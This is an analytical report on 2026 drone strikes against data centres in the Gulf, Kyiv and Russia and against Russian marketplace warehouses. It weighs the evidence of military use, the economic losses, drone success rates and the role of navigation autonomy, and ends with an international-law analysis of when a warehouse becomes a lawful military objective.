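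According to Just Security's translation, Iranian state television reported that the Revolutionary Guards wanted "to identify the role" that the data centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. This implies that Iran did not yet know what the role was, and Just Security points out that it is unclear how blowing up a building would reveal it. The Intercept instead reports that the aim was to "highlight" the centres' role, which would mean that Iran thought it already knew. One translated verb is a weak basis for judging what the Guards knew. Iran offered no public evidence that the buildings served an army.

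A much broader threat followed on 11 March, when Tasnim, a news agency close to the Iranian state, listed dozens of facilities in the region, including data centres owned by Microsoft and Google, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure" suitable for attack. Civil society groups reported that the United States and Israel had in turn struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

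### Was any military using the Amazon centres?

The US armed forces rely on Amazon, one of four companies with a Pentagon contract for cloud computing in military operations. American forces also reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, during the war, and Just Security assumes that this work ran in Amazon data centres. But Amazon has data centres all over the world, so this does not show that military work ran in the buildings that Iran hit.

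American rules make it less likely that those buildings held US military data. Pentagon contractors must store such data in the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorises an exception. Amazon also runs separate data centres for the Pentagon at undisclosed locations. Just Security considers running AI a more plausible use of the buildings than storing data, because time-sensitive operations benefit from having computers nearby.

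The Emirates, Bahrain, Israel or another country might also have used the centres. Israel's military reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft computers in the Netherlands, so a commercial building abroad can hold military intelligence. There is no public evidence that the Amazon sites held anything similar or that the strikes hampered any military.

### Russian strikes on data centres in Kyiv

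Russian attacks had damaged Ukrainian telecommunications sites before, including a major Kyiv data centre in July 2026. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* that the attacks became much more frequent on 23 September, when drones damaged several facilities and internet problems affected around 100,000 households in and around Kyiv.

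The severity varied by provider. Utels, whose core network equipment was in one of the damaged centres, restored service to most of its customers within about two hours. Pautina temporarily lost nearly half its network. Crazy Network had outages as far away as Vinnytsia and the Khmelnytskyi region, because a building in Kyiv can carry traffic for towns hundreds of kilometres away.

The day's attacks on Kyiv killed two people and injured at least 43, but these casualties cannot be attributed specifically to the strikes on data centres because the attacks also damaged homes, railway infrastructure and a historic market. NV's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026) added the hosting companies CityHost and MiroHost to the list of those affected after more facilities were damaged overnight. The Ukrainian technology site Internetua's *Росія атакувала дата-центри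 і спричинила перебої з інтернетом* (2026) ("Russia attacked data centres and caused internet disruption") reported that, according to MiroHost's founder, the data centre containing its equipment had been destroyed.

Russia's Defence Ministry claimed to have hit two data centres on 23 September, New-Telco and United DC. It alleged that they served Ukraine's Defence Ministry and its intelligence and security agencies. Antoniuk could not verify this, and Ukrainian authorities did not confirm that Russia had hit those two buildings. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha called the data centres critical civilian infrastructure and denied that they were military targets. He pointed out that people need the internet to receive warnings of missiles and drones.

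Over the next two and a half weeks the ministry announced further strikes, usually with a reason for each site:

- On 25 September it claimed that the DataGroup centre processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian army, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits DataGroup Data Center in Kiev Providing Ukraine Intel* (2026).
- On 27 September it announced strikes on Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telecommunications operator. It alleged that Omega Telecom provided the army with internet access and servers for storing large amounts of data, as the state broadcaster Vesti reported in *ВС РФ ударили по центрам обработки данных "Омега телеком" и "Киевстар"* (Казаков, 2026) ("Russian forces strike Omega Telecom and Kyivstar data centres").
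- On 29 September it named the Parkovy centre and one that it called Bimobail. Both handled data for the army, it claimed in Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Two Data Centers in Kiev and Cargo Vessels* (2026).
- On 30 September it described the De Novo centre as a main exchange point for the army's internet traffic, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026).
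- On 6 October it listed Parkovy again, together with Ukrtelecom, Giga and Podolsky. Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026) gives one general reason for all four, that they were used in the interests of the Ukrainian armed forces.
- On 10 October it claimed another Kyiv data centre, which it alleged the military used to handle intelligence, according to Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Kiev Data Center and Black Sea Supply Routes* (2026).

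The ministry had named at least 11 centres in total by 6 October. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026) counted at least eight major data centres hit in Kyiv, while Antoniuk later counted at least six damaged across Ukraine. Some of the claimed strikes may have missed. The counts are also hard to compare because several providers can keep equipment in the same building, so the number of affected companies may differ from the number of damaged buildings.

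Some of Russia's claims are plausible. Armies use commercial networks, and a provider as large as Kyivstar very likely has soldiers among its customers. Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reports that the ministry joked that the strikes of 27 September had forced Ukrainian troops into a "digital detox". But soldiers' internet use would implicate almost any large provider, just as their shopping would implicate any large online retailer. The claims about intelligence processing are more specific and would matter more if Russia could substantiate them.

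### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

On the night of 7–8 October, Ukrainian drones set fire to Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region south-east of Moscow. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, along with taxis, deliveries, payments and a large cloud business. The Moscow Times called the attack the first confirmed strike on Russian data infrastructure since the full-scale invasion of 2022. NASA's satellite fire-detection service showed a fire in the town that morning. Yandex shut the site down, and nobody was reported hurt.

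Two more strikes followed within days. On 9 October drones hit a Yandex data centre in the Kaluga region, disabling part of its infrastructure but injuring no employees. On 11 October a third site, near Vladimir, went completely offline. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes all three as "taken out", which slightly overstates the damage at Kaluga. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and the University of Oxford, adds that drones also struck a facility used by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

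The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*. Sasovo reportedly housed two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI, and Vladimir housed the third, so drones seem to have hit the sites of all three. Yandex did not say whether any of the supercomputers was damaged.

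After the first strike, Yandex's network connectivity fell to around 70% of normal, according to measurements by the monitoring group NetBlocks reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). At first, cloud services failed while search and taxis kept working. By the third strike, users had trouble with email, taxis, food orders and payments, and in some homes the company's voice assistant had stopped responding. Retailers, internet providers and an online psychotherapy service that depended on Yandex's computers also had problems. DIESL also mentions glucose monitors, which people with diabetes use to track their blood sugar.

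Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, but the company did not say how many lost service. It arranged for some customers to move to competing providers. It also changed its terms so that it was not liable for failures caused by drone strikes, as Wildberries had done in July.

Zelensky described the strikes on Yandex's data centres as retaliation. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters, adding that Russia had attacked Ukraine's data centres and was still doing so. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, also reports that Kyiv presented the strikes as a response to Russian attacks on similar targets. In July Zelensky had claimed that the first Wildberries warehouses supplied drone components, but in his reported remarks about Yandex he did not claim that its computers served the army.

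The army may still have used them. DIESL found that only about 5% of Russian public-sector internet domains appeared to depend directly on Yandex. This suggests most of the state's websites and email ran elsewhere, though it reveals little about private military networks or the jobs running on the supercomputers.

DIESL also found that Russia had more to lose from such attacks. Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while sanctions and Russia's own policies kept Russian systems at home. If Ukraine's armed forces also moved their data, this somewhat weakens Russia's claims about military data stored in Kyiv. It weakens the claims about internet traffic less, because messages between two Ukrainian units may still pass through a Kyiv exchange.

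On 29 October two professors of international law, Marko Milanovic and Michael Schmitt, published *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026), which analyses both countries' reasons for these attacks and four legal questions the attacks raise. The pro-Russian agency ANNA News publicised the part about Ukraine in *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России* ("Ukraine's forces violate international law with strikes on Russian data centres") (Коледа, 2026). According to ANNA News, the professors noted that Ukraine had not shown that the Russian sites had a military use. The agency states the violation as fact in its headline, but in its opening sentence it says only that the strikes may violate IHL.

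### How the attacks compare

| Attack | Evidence of military use | Known guidance | Scope of the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia on a warehouse in the Kyiv region, November 2026 | Claimed that it held army drones and parts; offered no evidence | Not disclosed | One building |
| Russia on Ukrainian data centres, September–October 2026 | Claimed that they carried traffic or handled intelligence for the army; no independent confirmation | Geran drones in at least one attack; method of steering not disclosed | Mostly single sites, but four together on 6 October |
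| Iran on Amazon data centres, March 2026 | Alluded to a military role; offered no public evidence | Shahed 136 drones, which normally fly to coordinates by satellite navigation | The listed threats covered dozens of sites |
| Ukraine on Yandex data centres, October 2026 | Zelensky cited retaliation; no public evidence | Drones; method of steering not disclosed | Data centres as a category |

Russia made the most specific claims about individual buildings, but specific claims are not necessarily better supported than vague ones. Military use is also harder to prove for a data centre than for a warehouse, because drone parts in a burned depot may leave recognisable wreckage, while a burned server does not show whether it held military or civilian data. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even cloud providers may not know what a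 particular data centre supports.

No published account indicates that the drones in these attacks used target-recognition software. Such software would have added little, because data centres and warehouses are fixed targets with known addresses. Russia's ministry credited "Geran" drone operators with the strikes of 27 September. The operators may have steered the drones by video, or they may only have entered the coordinates and launched them. Accuracy matters more in central Kyiv than at an isolated depot, however, because a drone that misses by a hundred metres could hit an apartment block. If the Bahrain drone was aimed at the data centre, it missed but came close enough to damage the building.

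The reasons attackers gave tended to become broader as the attacks went on. Russia first cited what New-Telco supposedly did for the Defence Ministry, then used a single phrase to cover four centres. Iran followed its strikes on one company with a list that included its competitors. Ukraine's reasons first concerned particular Wildberries warehouses, then the whole company, and then Ozon. Broad reasons are easier to announce and harder for outsiders to test because they require no knowledge of any one building.

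Euromaidan Press' *Russia and Ukraine justify their strikes the same way* argues that both countries describe the same kinds of target as military, but that the facts support only one of them. The Ukrainian outlet is not neutral, but it is right that the same justification can be true of one building and false of another. For a data centre, the deciding facts would be in contracts, customer lists and traffic records, which companies have commercial reasons to keep private.

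## What have the strikes achieved, and how much is due to autonomy?

The warehouse strikes have cost Russian sellers a lot of money. There is little evidence that they have weakened the Russian army, and none that they have changed the Kremlin's policy on the war. Navigation software probably helped more drones reach the warehouses, but Ukraine was also launching far more drones than before, at huge buildings that burn easily and probably had no air defences of their own.

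### What the fires cost

The most widely quoted estimate is that sellers lost goods worth 215 to 280 billion rubles, or up to $3.4 billion. Sergei Semko of Data Insight gave it to Forbes Russia in early August. According to Meduza's *Forbes Russia* (2026), he scaled it up from a 2024 fire at a 112,000-square-metre Wildberries warehouse in St Petersburg, after which sellers received nearly 35 billion rubles for lost stock. That is about 310,000 rubles per square metre, so his estimate implies that 690,000 to 900,000 square metres had burned. It assumes the warehouses hit in 2026 were as full as the one in St Petersburg. It also leaves out the 3 August attack in the Vladimir region, according to Radio Svoboda's *Forbes*.

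Ten days later Semko put sellers' losses at 445 to 508 billion rubles, according to Meduza's *Wildberries and sellers’ combined losses from Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). At the same rate per square metre, that would mean 1.4 to 1.6 million square metres of lost storage, close to DW's estimate for that time. The increase may therefore mostly reflect additional fires. Komersant Ukrainian's *600–800 billion rubles* reports that Margarita Evstigneeva, who heads an association of suppliers to online marketplaces, put the lost goods at only 200 to 300 billion rubles. With lost profits, her total is 600 to 700 billion.

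The damage is severe for Wildberries and the businesses that depend on it, but much smaller for the economy as a whole. Semko expected rebuilding to cost the company another 147 to 279 billion rubles, bringing his total for Wildberries and its sellers to between 600 and 800 billion. Even 800 billion is only 6 or 7% of what Russians spent online in 2025. Russia has more than 60 million square metres of good warehouse space, so losing 1.5 million would remove about 2.5% of it. An industry analyst told Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026) in July that he did not expect a "logistical collapse".

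### Who paid for it

Sellers seem to have borne most of the losses, and few had insured their stock. Tatyana Kim, the head of Wildberries, said the company had no legal duty to compensate them, according to The Moscow Times' *Can Russia's Amazon Survive Ukraine's Drone Campaign?* (2026). But Wildberries began making voluntary payments in July, starting with more than 88,000 of the smallest sellers at its Elektrostal site (Fortune, 2026).

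Some sellers were still waiting for compensation in late November. One had received about 20% of the value of its burned goods in July, and another about 15% over the summer, but neither had received anything since. The owner of the clothing brand Finn Flare said the brand had lost more than 200 million rubles of stock and received nothing, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Wildberries sellers in Russia complain of unpaid compensation for destroyed goods* (2026). These complaints are not a representative sample, and Kim told Vesti on 11 November that no substantial number of sellers had left. The company had begun a third round of voluntary payments on 1 October.

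Sellers also complain of late payment for goods that customers have bought. They told the radio station Business FM that the delays had become systematic in August and that many of them had already lost their businesses as a result, according to BFM.ru's *Wildberries по-прежнему задерживает выплаты своим селлерам* (2026) ("Wildberries is still delaying payments to its sellers"). Meduza's *Losses from Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026) describes a plausible mechanism. Wildberries takes the buyer's money immediately, pays the seller much later and uses the cash in the meantime. New money covers old bills while sales grow, but if sales fall, the company runs short and delays its payments further.

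The state has taken on part of the cost. In August the Finance Ministry planned to support Wildberries and its sellers mainly through tax deferrals and payment by instalments. In November the government refined its support rules so that a business selling on both Wildberries and Ozon can count its combined losses, according to BFM.ru's *Правительство уточнило, как будет оказываться поддержка селлерам Ozon и Wildberries* (2026) ("Government clarifies how it will support Ozon and Wildberries sellers").

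The drones did not cause every business failure. Semko pointed out that small firms were already coping with higher taxes, new regulations and a fuel crisis, and called the combination "almost a perfect storm".

### Ozon, prices and recovery

Analysts expected Ozon to gain from Wildberries' losses. A forecast made before the strikes put Wildberries' share of the online market at 45% and Ozon's at 32% by the end of 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Wildberries, Ozon growth slows as marketplace dominance reaches 77%* (2026). The reports of Ozon's gains contain no sales figures from after July, so it is unclear how much trade moved to Ozon.

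Any advantage was short-lived, because Ukraine began striking Ozon five weeks later. Meduza's *Ozon was the big winner from Wildberries’ ruin* (2026) reports that Ozon's shares fell 28% before recovering part of the loss. The news outlet Agentstvo calculated that the first three days of strikes affected 233,000 square metres, or 6% of Ozon's warehouse space. Based on the 5 million square metres Ozon had at the end of 2025, the share would be nearer 5%. Either way, investors were apparently more worried about future strikes than about the space already lost.

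Both companies adapted by keeping fewer goods in large warehouses. Ozon had moved valuable items to its pickup points before the first strike. By November Wildberries had redistributed its stock and relied more on a scheme in which sellers store goods themselves until a customer orders them, according to Vedomosti's *Wildberries изменила систему хранения товаров после атак* (2026) ("Wildberries changes its storage system after attacks"). This reduces the loss from any one fire, but it leaves sellers to find their own storage and probably slows some deliveries.

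Higher prices remain a prediction. In The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes on Wildberries warehouses put Russians in a real jam* (2026), the economist Konstantin Sonin expected damaged logistics to make goods more expensive and subsidised loans to Wildberries to add to inflation. *Russia's e-commerce turnover rises 19% to RUB7.2 trillion in H1 2026* (Aris, 2026) reports that online sales grew by 18.7% in the first half of 2026. Much slower growth in the second half would suggest wider damage, though the fuel crisis and higher taxes would also have contributed.

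### Has the Russian army run short?

Ukraine's Defence Ministry claims that the strikes are complicating the enemy's logistics. For the warehouses, that claim rests on the ministry's word alone.

The Russian army uses online marketplaces. Pavel Luzin of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank, told The Kyiv Independent that official procurement mostly covers arms, so units and soldiers have to buy many other things themselves, including uniforms, generators and drones. But Meduza's military observer, Dmitry Kuznets, said that direct purchases by units had been falling as a share of supply and that marketplaces were "not the main supply channel". An analyst at the Conflict Intelligence Team, which investigates the Russian military, told Novaya Gazeta Europe that the risk to army supplies was minimal.

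Soldiers could also keep ordering from Wildberries. In late July the company deleted a search tag for military goods that had covered more than 200,000 listings, but the goods stayed on sale, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian marketplace removes ‘special military operation’ tag from site* (2026). Body armour moved to "Sports" and drone parts to "TV, Audio, Photo and Video Equipment".

The most direct evidence from the front is a single remark reported in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 16, 2026*. The deputy commander of a Ukrainian battalion near Sumy said on 16 August that the Russians there showed no signs of a weapons shortage. He had no reason to exaggerate how well the Russians were supplied, but he was describing one sector a month into the campaign. A shortage of radios or vests would also be harder to notice from across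 the front line than a shortage of shells.

The strikes could also help Ukraine by drawing air defences away from the front. The Institute for the Study of War assesses that the campaign has put more pressure on already overstretched air defences. The clearest example of such a move, however, predates the warehouse strikes. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in June Russia put a Pantsir air-defence system on a tower near the Moscow refinery, and that Ukrainian experts thought it had come from the front because of its metal casing.

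There is no public evidence that Russia has similarly moved launchers to protect a warehouse. The repeated fires at large hubs suggest that Russia either lacked launchers to protect these hubs or chose to use them elsewhere. If so, the strikes did not draw launchers away from the front, but Russia still had to fire missiles at drones heading for the warehouses. This matters because Russia uses some types of missile faster than it can make them, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

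### Has the campaign changed Russian politics?

Karas, the Ukrainian regimental commander, hoped that the strikes would push Moscow back to negotiations. American envoys met both presidents in November, but the talks did not affect the fighting, according to the Associated Press' *Russia says its defenses intercepted over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026). Nothing in the public record links those meetings to the warehouse strikes.

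Putin responded by saying that Kyiv had "opened Pandora's box" and promising to attack Ukraine's most sensitive economic sectors. Russia's strikes on data centres in Kyiv became much more frequent a month later. Russia might have attacked them anyway, since it had been hitting Ukrainian parcel depots long before July.

Evidence about public opinion is weaker. OSW's *Ukrainian attacks pose a growing problem for the Russian economy* (2026) argued that the strikes complicated the Kremlin's campaign for September's parliamentary election and could worsen the public mood. But the mood had already been worsening for months, which OSW also attributed to economic problems, attacks on fuel supplies and unpopular government decisions. OSW cited no poll that isolates the effect of the warehouse strikes. To detect an effect, a pollster would need to compare opinion before and after July, ideally in regions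 with and without a burned warehouse.

Sellers directed much of their anger at Wildberries, and nearly all of those who complained publicly after the first strikes demanded full compensation from it. Business owners are even less able to pressure Putin. According to Chatham House's *Will Ukraine’s Wildberries attacks force Putin to the negotiating table?* (2026), Russia's business elites seemed more dependent on the Kremlin than ever. Tax relief for Wildberries and its sellers probably increases that dependence.

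### How the oil campaign compares

The effects of Ukraine's attacks on refineries are easier to measure. Russian diesel production fell from 7.5 million tonnes a month to 5.9 million in April and May 2026, a drop of 21%, according to Defence Blog's *Cheap drones are beating Russia’s billion-dollar air defenses* (2026). Tanks and army trucks run on diesel, so the possible military effect is also more direct than that of hitting a warehouse of mostly consumer goods. Attacks in November affected about 60% of Russia's refining capacity, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026), though not all of that capacity necessarily stopped operating.

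The oil campaign has had mixed results too. OSW found that Russia exported about a million barrels a day more crude in June than a year earlier because it could not refine it at home. The extra export income offset some of the damage.

Ukraine has to divide its drones between refineries and warehouses. Refinery strikes became less frequent just as the warehouse strikes began, and Russian refining recovered by 400,000 barrels a day between 16 and 22 July. The recovery suggests that sending drones to the first warehouses may have somewhat reduced the pressure on fuel supplies. By the end of the month, however, Ukraine was attacking both heavily at the same time.

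### How many drones get through?

Russia's Defence Ministry publishes how many drones it claims to have shot down, but not how many Ukraine launched or how many hit something. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drones every day* (2026) used those claims as a rough measure of launches. By that measure, launches rose from 110 in January 2024 to more than 7,000 in March 2026. The article calls the ministry unreliable but found that its figures broadly matched Ukrainian ones. In October 2025, for example, the ministry claimed to have shot down an average of 122 drones a day, while Zelensky said Ukraine was launching 100 to 150.

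The claims then more than doubled. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) ("15,800 drones shot down over Russia in November") gives totals of 18,200 for August, 19,000 for October and 15,800 for November. These totals alone cannot give an interception rate because they leave out the drones that got through.

Ukrainian and British sources give several success rates, which count different things:

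- A Ukrainian officer in the long-range drone programme said in an interview reported in June 2026 that 20 to 30% of drones penetrate Russian air defences.
- Ukrainian officers told the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, that about 10 drones typically reach a well-defended site out of a salvo of 100 to 150. That is 7 to 10%.
- RUSI concluded in December 2025 that less than 10% of munitions in Ukrainian strikes had reached a target and that fewer still had had an effect, as quoted by CEPA.

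The officer's figure of 20 to 30% is the share of drones that get past the air defences, and those drones can still get lost. Defence Blog treats it as a hit rate and applies it to the 8,973 drones that Russia claimed to have shot down in May, which gives 1,800 to 2,700 strikes. That is the wrong base, because drones that were shot down did not hit anything. If those 8,973 were the 70 to 80% that failed to get through, about 2,200 to 3,800 others did get through, and an unknown share of them hit their targets.

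In December 2025 UNITED24 Media reported that the FP-1 accounted for 59% of Ukraine's long-range strike missions and 54% of confirmed hits. The figures came from Ukraine's General Staff through the trade publication Defense Express. The 54% is the FP-1's share of all confirmed hits, not the percentage of FP-1s that hit their targets. If missions are comparable, the FP-1 scored about 18% fewer confirmed hits per mission than Ukraine's other long-range drones combined ((54/59) ÷ (46/41) ≈ 0.82).

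According to the same report, the FP-1 has the best record for completing its route and the highest overall effectiveness. Both statements could be true if commanders send FP-1s against harder targets, or if the General Staff was taking cost into account. An FP-1 costs a third as much as a Liutyi, so it could hit somewhat less often and still be better value.

### What better navigation adds

Autonomy in the warehouse strikes mainly means navigating despite jamming, since there is no public evidence that the drones used target-recognition software. Better navigation could increase the number of hits by getting more of the surviving drones to the site. Suppose that Ukraine launches 20 drones at a warehouse, 30% survive the air defences, half of the survivors reach the site, and 70% of those hit the building. The expected number of hits is 20 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 2.1. These percentages are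 illustrative, although the 30% survival rate is the top of the Ukrainian officer's range.

| Scenario | Drones | Survive defences | Reach the site | Hit on arrival | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 30% | 50% | 70% | 2.1 |
| Better navigation | 20 | 30% | 80% | 70% | 3.4 |
| More drones | 32 | 30% | 50% | 70% | 3.4 |
| Weaker defences | 20 | 60% | 50% | 70% | 4.2 |
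| Better navigation and more drones | 32 | 30% | 80% | 70% | 5.4 |

Better navigation therefore has the same effect as adding 12 drones to the raid. At $55,000 each, those would cost $660,000, or $33,000 for every drone in the original raid. Adding a camera and computer that improved navigation this much would be cheaper if they cost less than $33,000 per drone. Small computers like those investigators found in the Molniya cost a few hundred dollars, so the equipment could easily pay for itself if it works.

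But if half of the surviving drones already reach the site, perfect navigation would at most double the hits. The number of drones has no such limit, and Russia's monthly count of downed drones rose more than 140-fold between January 2024 and November 2026. On these assumptions, mass production explains much more of the growth in strikes than better navigation does.

The result would be different if jamming made nearly every drone without map matching miss its target. Raising the share that reach the site from 5% to 80% would multiply the hits by 16. The early refinery strikes suggest that the starting share was higher than 5%. By October 2025 FP-1s were already hitting refineries 1,350 kilometres inside Russia, while Ukraine's long-range drones reportedly steered by GPS alone. Russian jamming may have become more effective since then.

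### Decoys, stretched defences and soft targets

The table assumes that air defences stop the same share of every raid, but a large raid can overload them. If the defenders had only enough missiles to shoot down 14 drones, six out of 20 would still get through, and 10 out of 24. With the original navigation, a raid of 24 would score 3.5 hits, so adding four drones would achieve slightly more than adding 12 does in the table.

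Decoys have a similar effect at a lower price. Ukraine builds some from cheap materials, without warheads, so that Russia wastes missiles on them. If 10 decoys flew with the 20 armed drones and the defenders could not tell them apart, 16 of the 30 aircraft would get through. About 11 of those would be armed, enough for 3.7 hits. Nobody outside Ukraine's forces knows what share of its drones are decoys. For comparison, about 40% of the Shahed-type drones that Russia launched in December 2025 were decoys, according to figures in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026).

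The choice of target matters as much as any of this. RUSI's researchers found that Ukraine had become better at finding undefended sites, and often chose those where flammable or sensitive materials let a few drones cause cascading damage. Warehouses fit that description well. The military analyst Kirill Mikhailov told Novaya Gazeta Europe that setting fire to one is far easier than hitting a single distillation unit at a refinery. A drone that misses by 100 metres may still burn down a warehouse, but at a refinery it might hit a car park.

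A Ukrainian officer quoted by Defence Blog said that the General Staff sets the targets and that drone units only advise on how to attack them. Much of the campaign's success may therefore come from planners choosing buildings that an ordinary drone could find and set on fire.

Autonomy's share of the credit can't be stated as a fixed percentage, because the factors multiply one another. In the table, better navigation and a larger number of drones each add about 1.3 hits alone, but together they add 3.3. Cheap production also improves navigation directly. Fire Point builds so many FP-1s that it can deliberately destroy several a day in tests. According to UNITED24 Media, Defense Express describes this as impossible for most other Ukrainian developers.

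### What data would separate the causes?

Ukraine could answer much of the question from its own launch records. For each drone, analysts would need to know the model, the navigation equipment, whether it was a decoy, how heavily Russia jammed the route and how well Russia defended the target. They would also need to know whether the drone was shot down, got lost or hit its target. Publishing these records would help Russia, so outsiders are unlikely to see them while the war continues.

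Even complete records could be misleading, because commanders may send the drones with the best navigation to the most heavily defended targets. Those drones might then hit less often than simpler ones, even if the equipment makes them more likely to hit any given target. The fairest test would randomly mix drones with and without map matching in the same raid, on the same route and against the same building. Fire Point or the Ukrainian forces may already have done this, since it is an obvious way to decide which equipment to buy.

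## When does a warehouse become a lawful target?

Whether an army may attack a warehouse depends first on the definition of a military objective in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I. Lawyers broadly accept this definition but disagree about how to apply it to a building full of ordinary goods, some of which will end up with soldiers.

### The two-part test

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action". Destroying, capturing or disabling all or part of the object must also offer "a definite military advantage" in "the circumstances ruling at the time". Evidence that a building meets one of these conditions does not prove that it meets the other.

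The first part is whether the building contributes to the enemy's military action. Military action includes supplying forces as well as fighting, so a depot can contribute from a thousand kilometres away. Michael Schmitt writes in Just Security's July primer that the contribution must be real rather than speculative, but that the enemy need not depend on it.

Lawyers disagree about how closely an object must be linked to the fighting to be a lawful target. A study group of the International Law Association wanted "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting", but under the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, the object's contribution to military action need not be direct or proximate. Just Security's article on the Amazon data centres cites both and treats the threshold as fairly low.

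The second part of the test requires the attacker to expect a concrete military gain. Reducing the enemy's tax revenue or morale does not count. A warehouse that is about to send drone parts to the front easily passes, because burning it stops the delivery.

Military advantage is harder to establish when the goods are replaceable. If a warehouse holds 20 radios for a brigade, and the brigade's supporters could order 20 identical ones from another warehouse the same afternoon, a fire would delay the radios by a few days. Just Security's data-centre article argues that destroying one copy of military data still gives a definite, though limited, advantage. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy are more doubtful, writing in Articles of War's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that destroying one server might not give the required advantage if the same information is stored elsewhere.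 Unlike copied data, a burned radio is lost permanently, but the advantage of burning a few cheap ones is still slight.

### How a warehouse gains and loses military status

An object qualifies by nature if it is inherently military, like a fighter jet or an air-defence system. A retailer's warehouse does not qualify this way, because the same building could hold toys or drone motors. Some experts have suggested that oil installations and main transport routes qualify by nature. Schmitt disagrees, partly because an object's nature is permanent, so a refinery that qualified by nature would remain a possible target even if it supplied only civilians.

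Location matters when an object's position is militarily important, as with a bridge on the enemy's only supply route. It is hard to see how this would apply to an online shop's depot near Moscow.

The remaining criteria are use, meaning how the enemy is using the building now, and purpose, meaning how the enemy intends to use it. Under the purpose criterion, an attacker with reliable evidence that shells are coming to a depot need not wait for them to arrive. The evidence must be good enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the building, not just that it could, since an army could store shells in almost any warehouse.

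A building that qualifies as a military objective by use or purpose can become civilian again, so intelligence about it may be out of date within months. The test applies to the circumstances at the time of the attack, and protection returns when the military use ends and there is no good reason to expect it to resume.

The quantity of military goods in the building affects its status, but the amount of civilian business does not. Meduza's explainer on the strikes suggests otherwise, stating that an attacker could hit a warehouse packed with weapons but not one where weapons were a negligible share of the stock. This conflates the building's status with the later weighing of civilian harm. Even if drone motors made up only 1% of the stock in an enormous hall, there could be tens of thousands of them, and destroying them could offer a definite advantage.

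### Four versions of one warehouse

Suppose a commander is considering attacking a warehouse that stocks electronics, including motors and cameras that fit small attack drones. The warehouse's legal status depends on where those parts are going.

| What the warehouse does | Effective contribution | Definite military advantage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly forwards drone parts to military units | Yes, by use | Usually, because a fire would interrupt supplies | Military objective |
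| Holds parts that the army has ordered | Yes, while the parts are there | Depends on how many there are and how easily the army could replace them | Military objective if the order is substantial |
| Sells parts that anyone may buy | No | None | Civilian object |
| Forwarded parts to units but stopped last month | No, unless deliveries are going to resume | None, unless deliveries are going to resume | Civilian object in most cases |

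The warehouse that forwards parts is the easiest case. Schmitt describes such a building as a node in the military supply chain. Because it regularly does this work, it qualifies as a lawful target by its current use, and the commander would not have to time the attack for when a consignment was present.

An army order has a similar effect, but the effect may not last as long. On Schmitt's reasoning, parts are ordinary stock until the military buys them or someone definitively commits them to military production, when they become military supplies awaiting delivery. An order for 5,000 motors could therefore make the warehouse a military objective until the motors leave. Even five motors would make a real contribution, but the commander would struggle to show that destroying them offered a definite advantage.

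A warehouse that sells to anyone does not qualify as a lawful target, even if the commander is sure that some soldiers shop there. Nobody has committed the motors on its shelves to the army, and a soldier might never buy them. If a possible sale to a soldier were enough, every electronics shop in Russia and Ukraine would be a target.

Whether the warehouse that stopped supplying the army last month is still a military objective depends on why it stopped. The building is civilian again if the army's contract ended and the parts now go to hobbyists. It still qualifies by purpose, meaning its intended future use, if deliveries paused while workers repaired the loading dock and the next consignment is already booked.

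The marketplaces show how hard it can be to tell whether a military use has ended. Wildberries deleted its search tag for military goods in July, but Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that it kept selling them. In September, Meduza's *Despite Ukrainian strikes, Russian online marketplaces Ozon and Wildberries are still selling* (2026) described an "anti-drone" blanket still on sale, with reviews from buyers who had ordered it for soldiers. If a warehouse was supplying the army, deleting a tag did not end that use. But the continued sales do not prove that any warehouse supplied the army, because a shop that sells helmets to anyone is still a civilian object.

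### Is a marketplace a supply node?

Schmitt concluded in July that the Wildberries warehouses were contributing effectively to Russia's military action if Zelensky was right that they were supplying parts for drones and navigation equipment. They would then be military objectives, provided that destroying them also offered a definite advantage. Schmitt left open whether the claim was true and whether Ukraine's intelligence was good enough to rely on.

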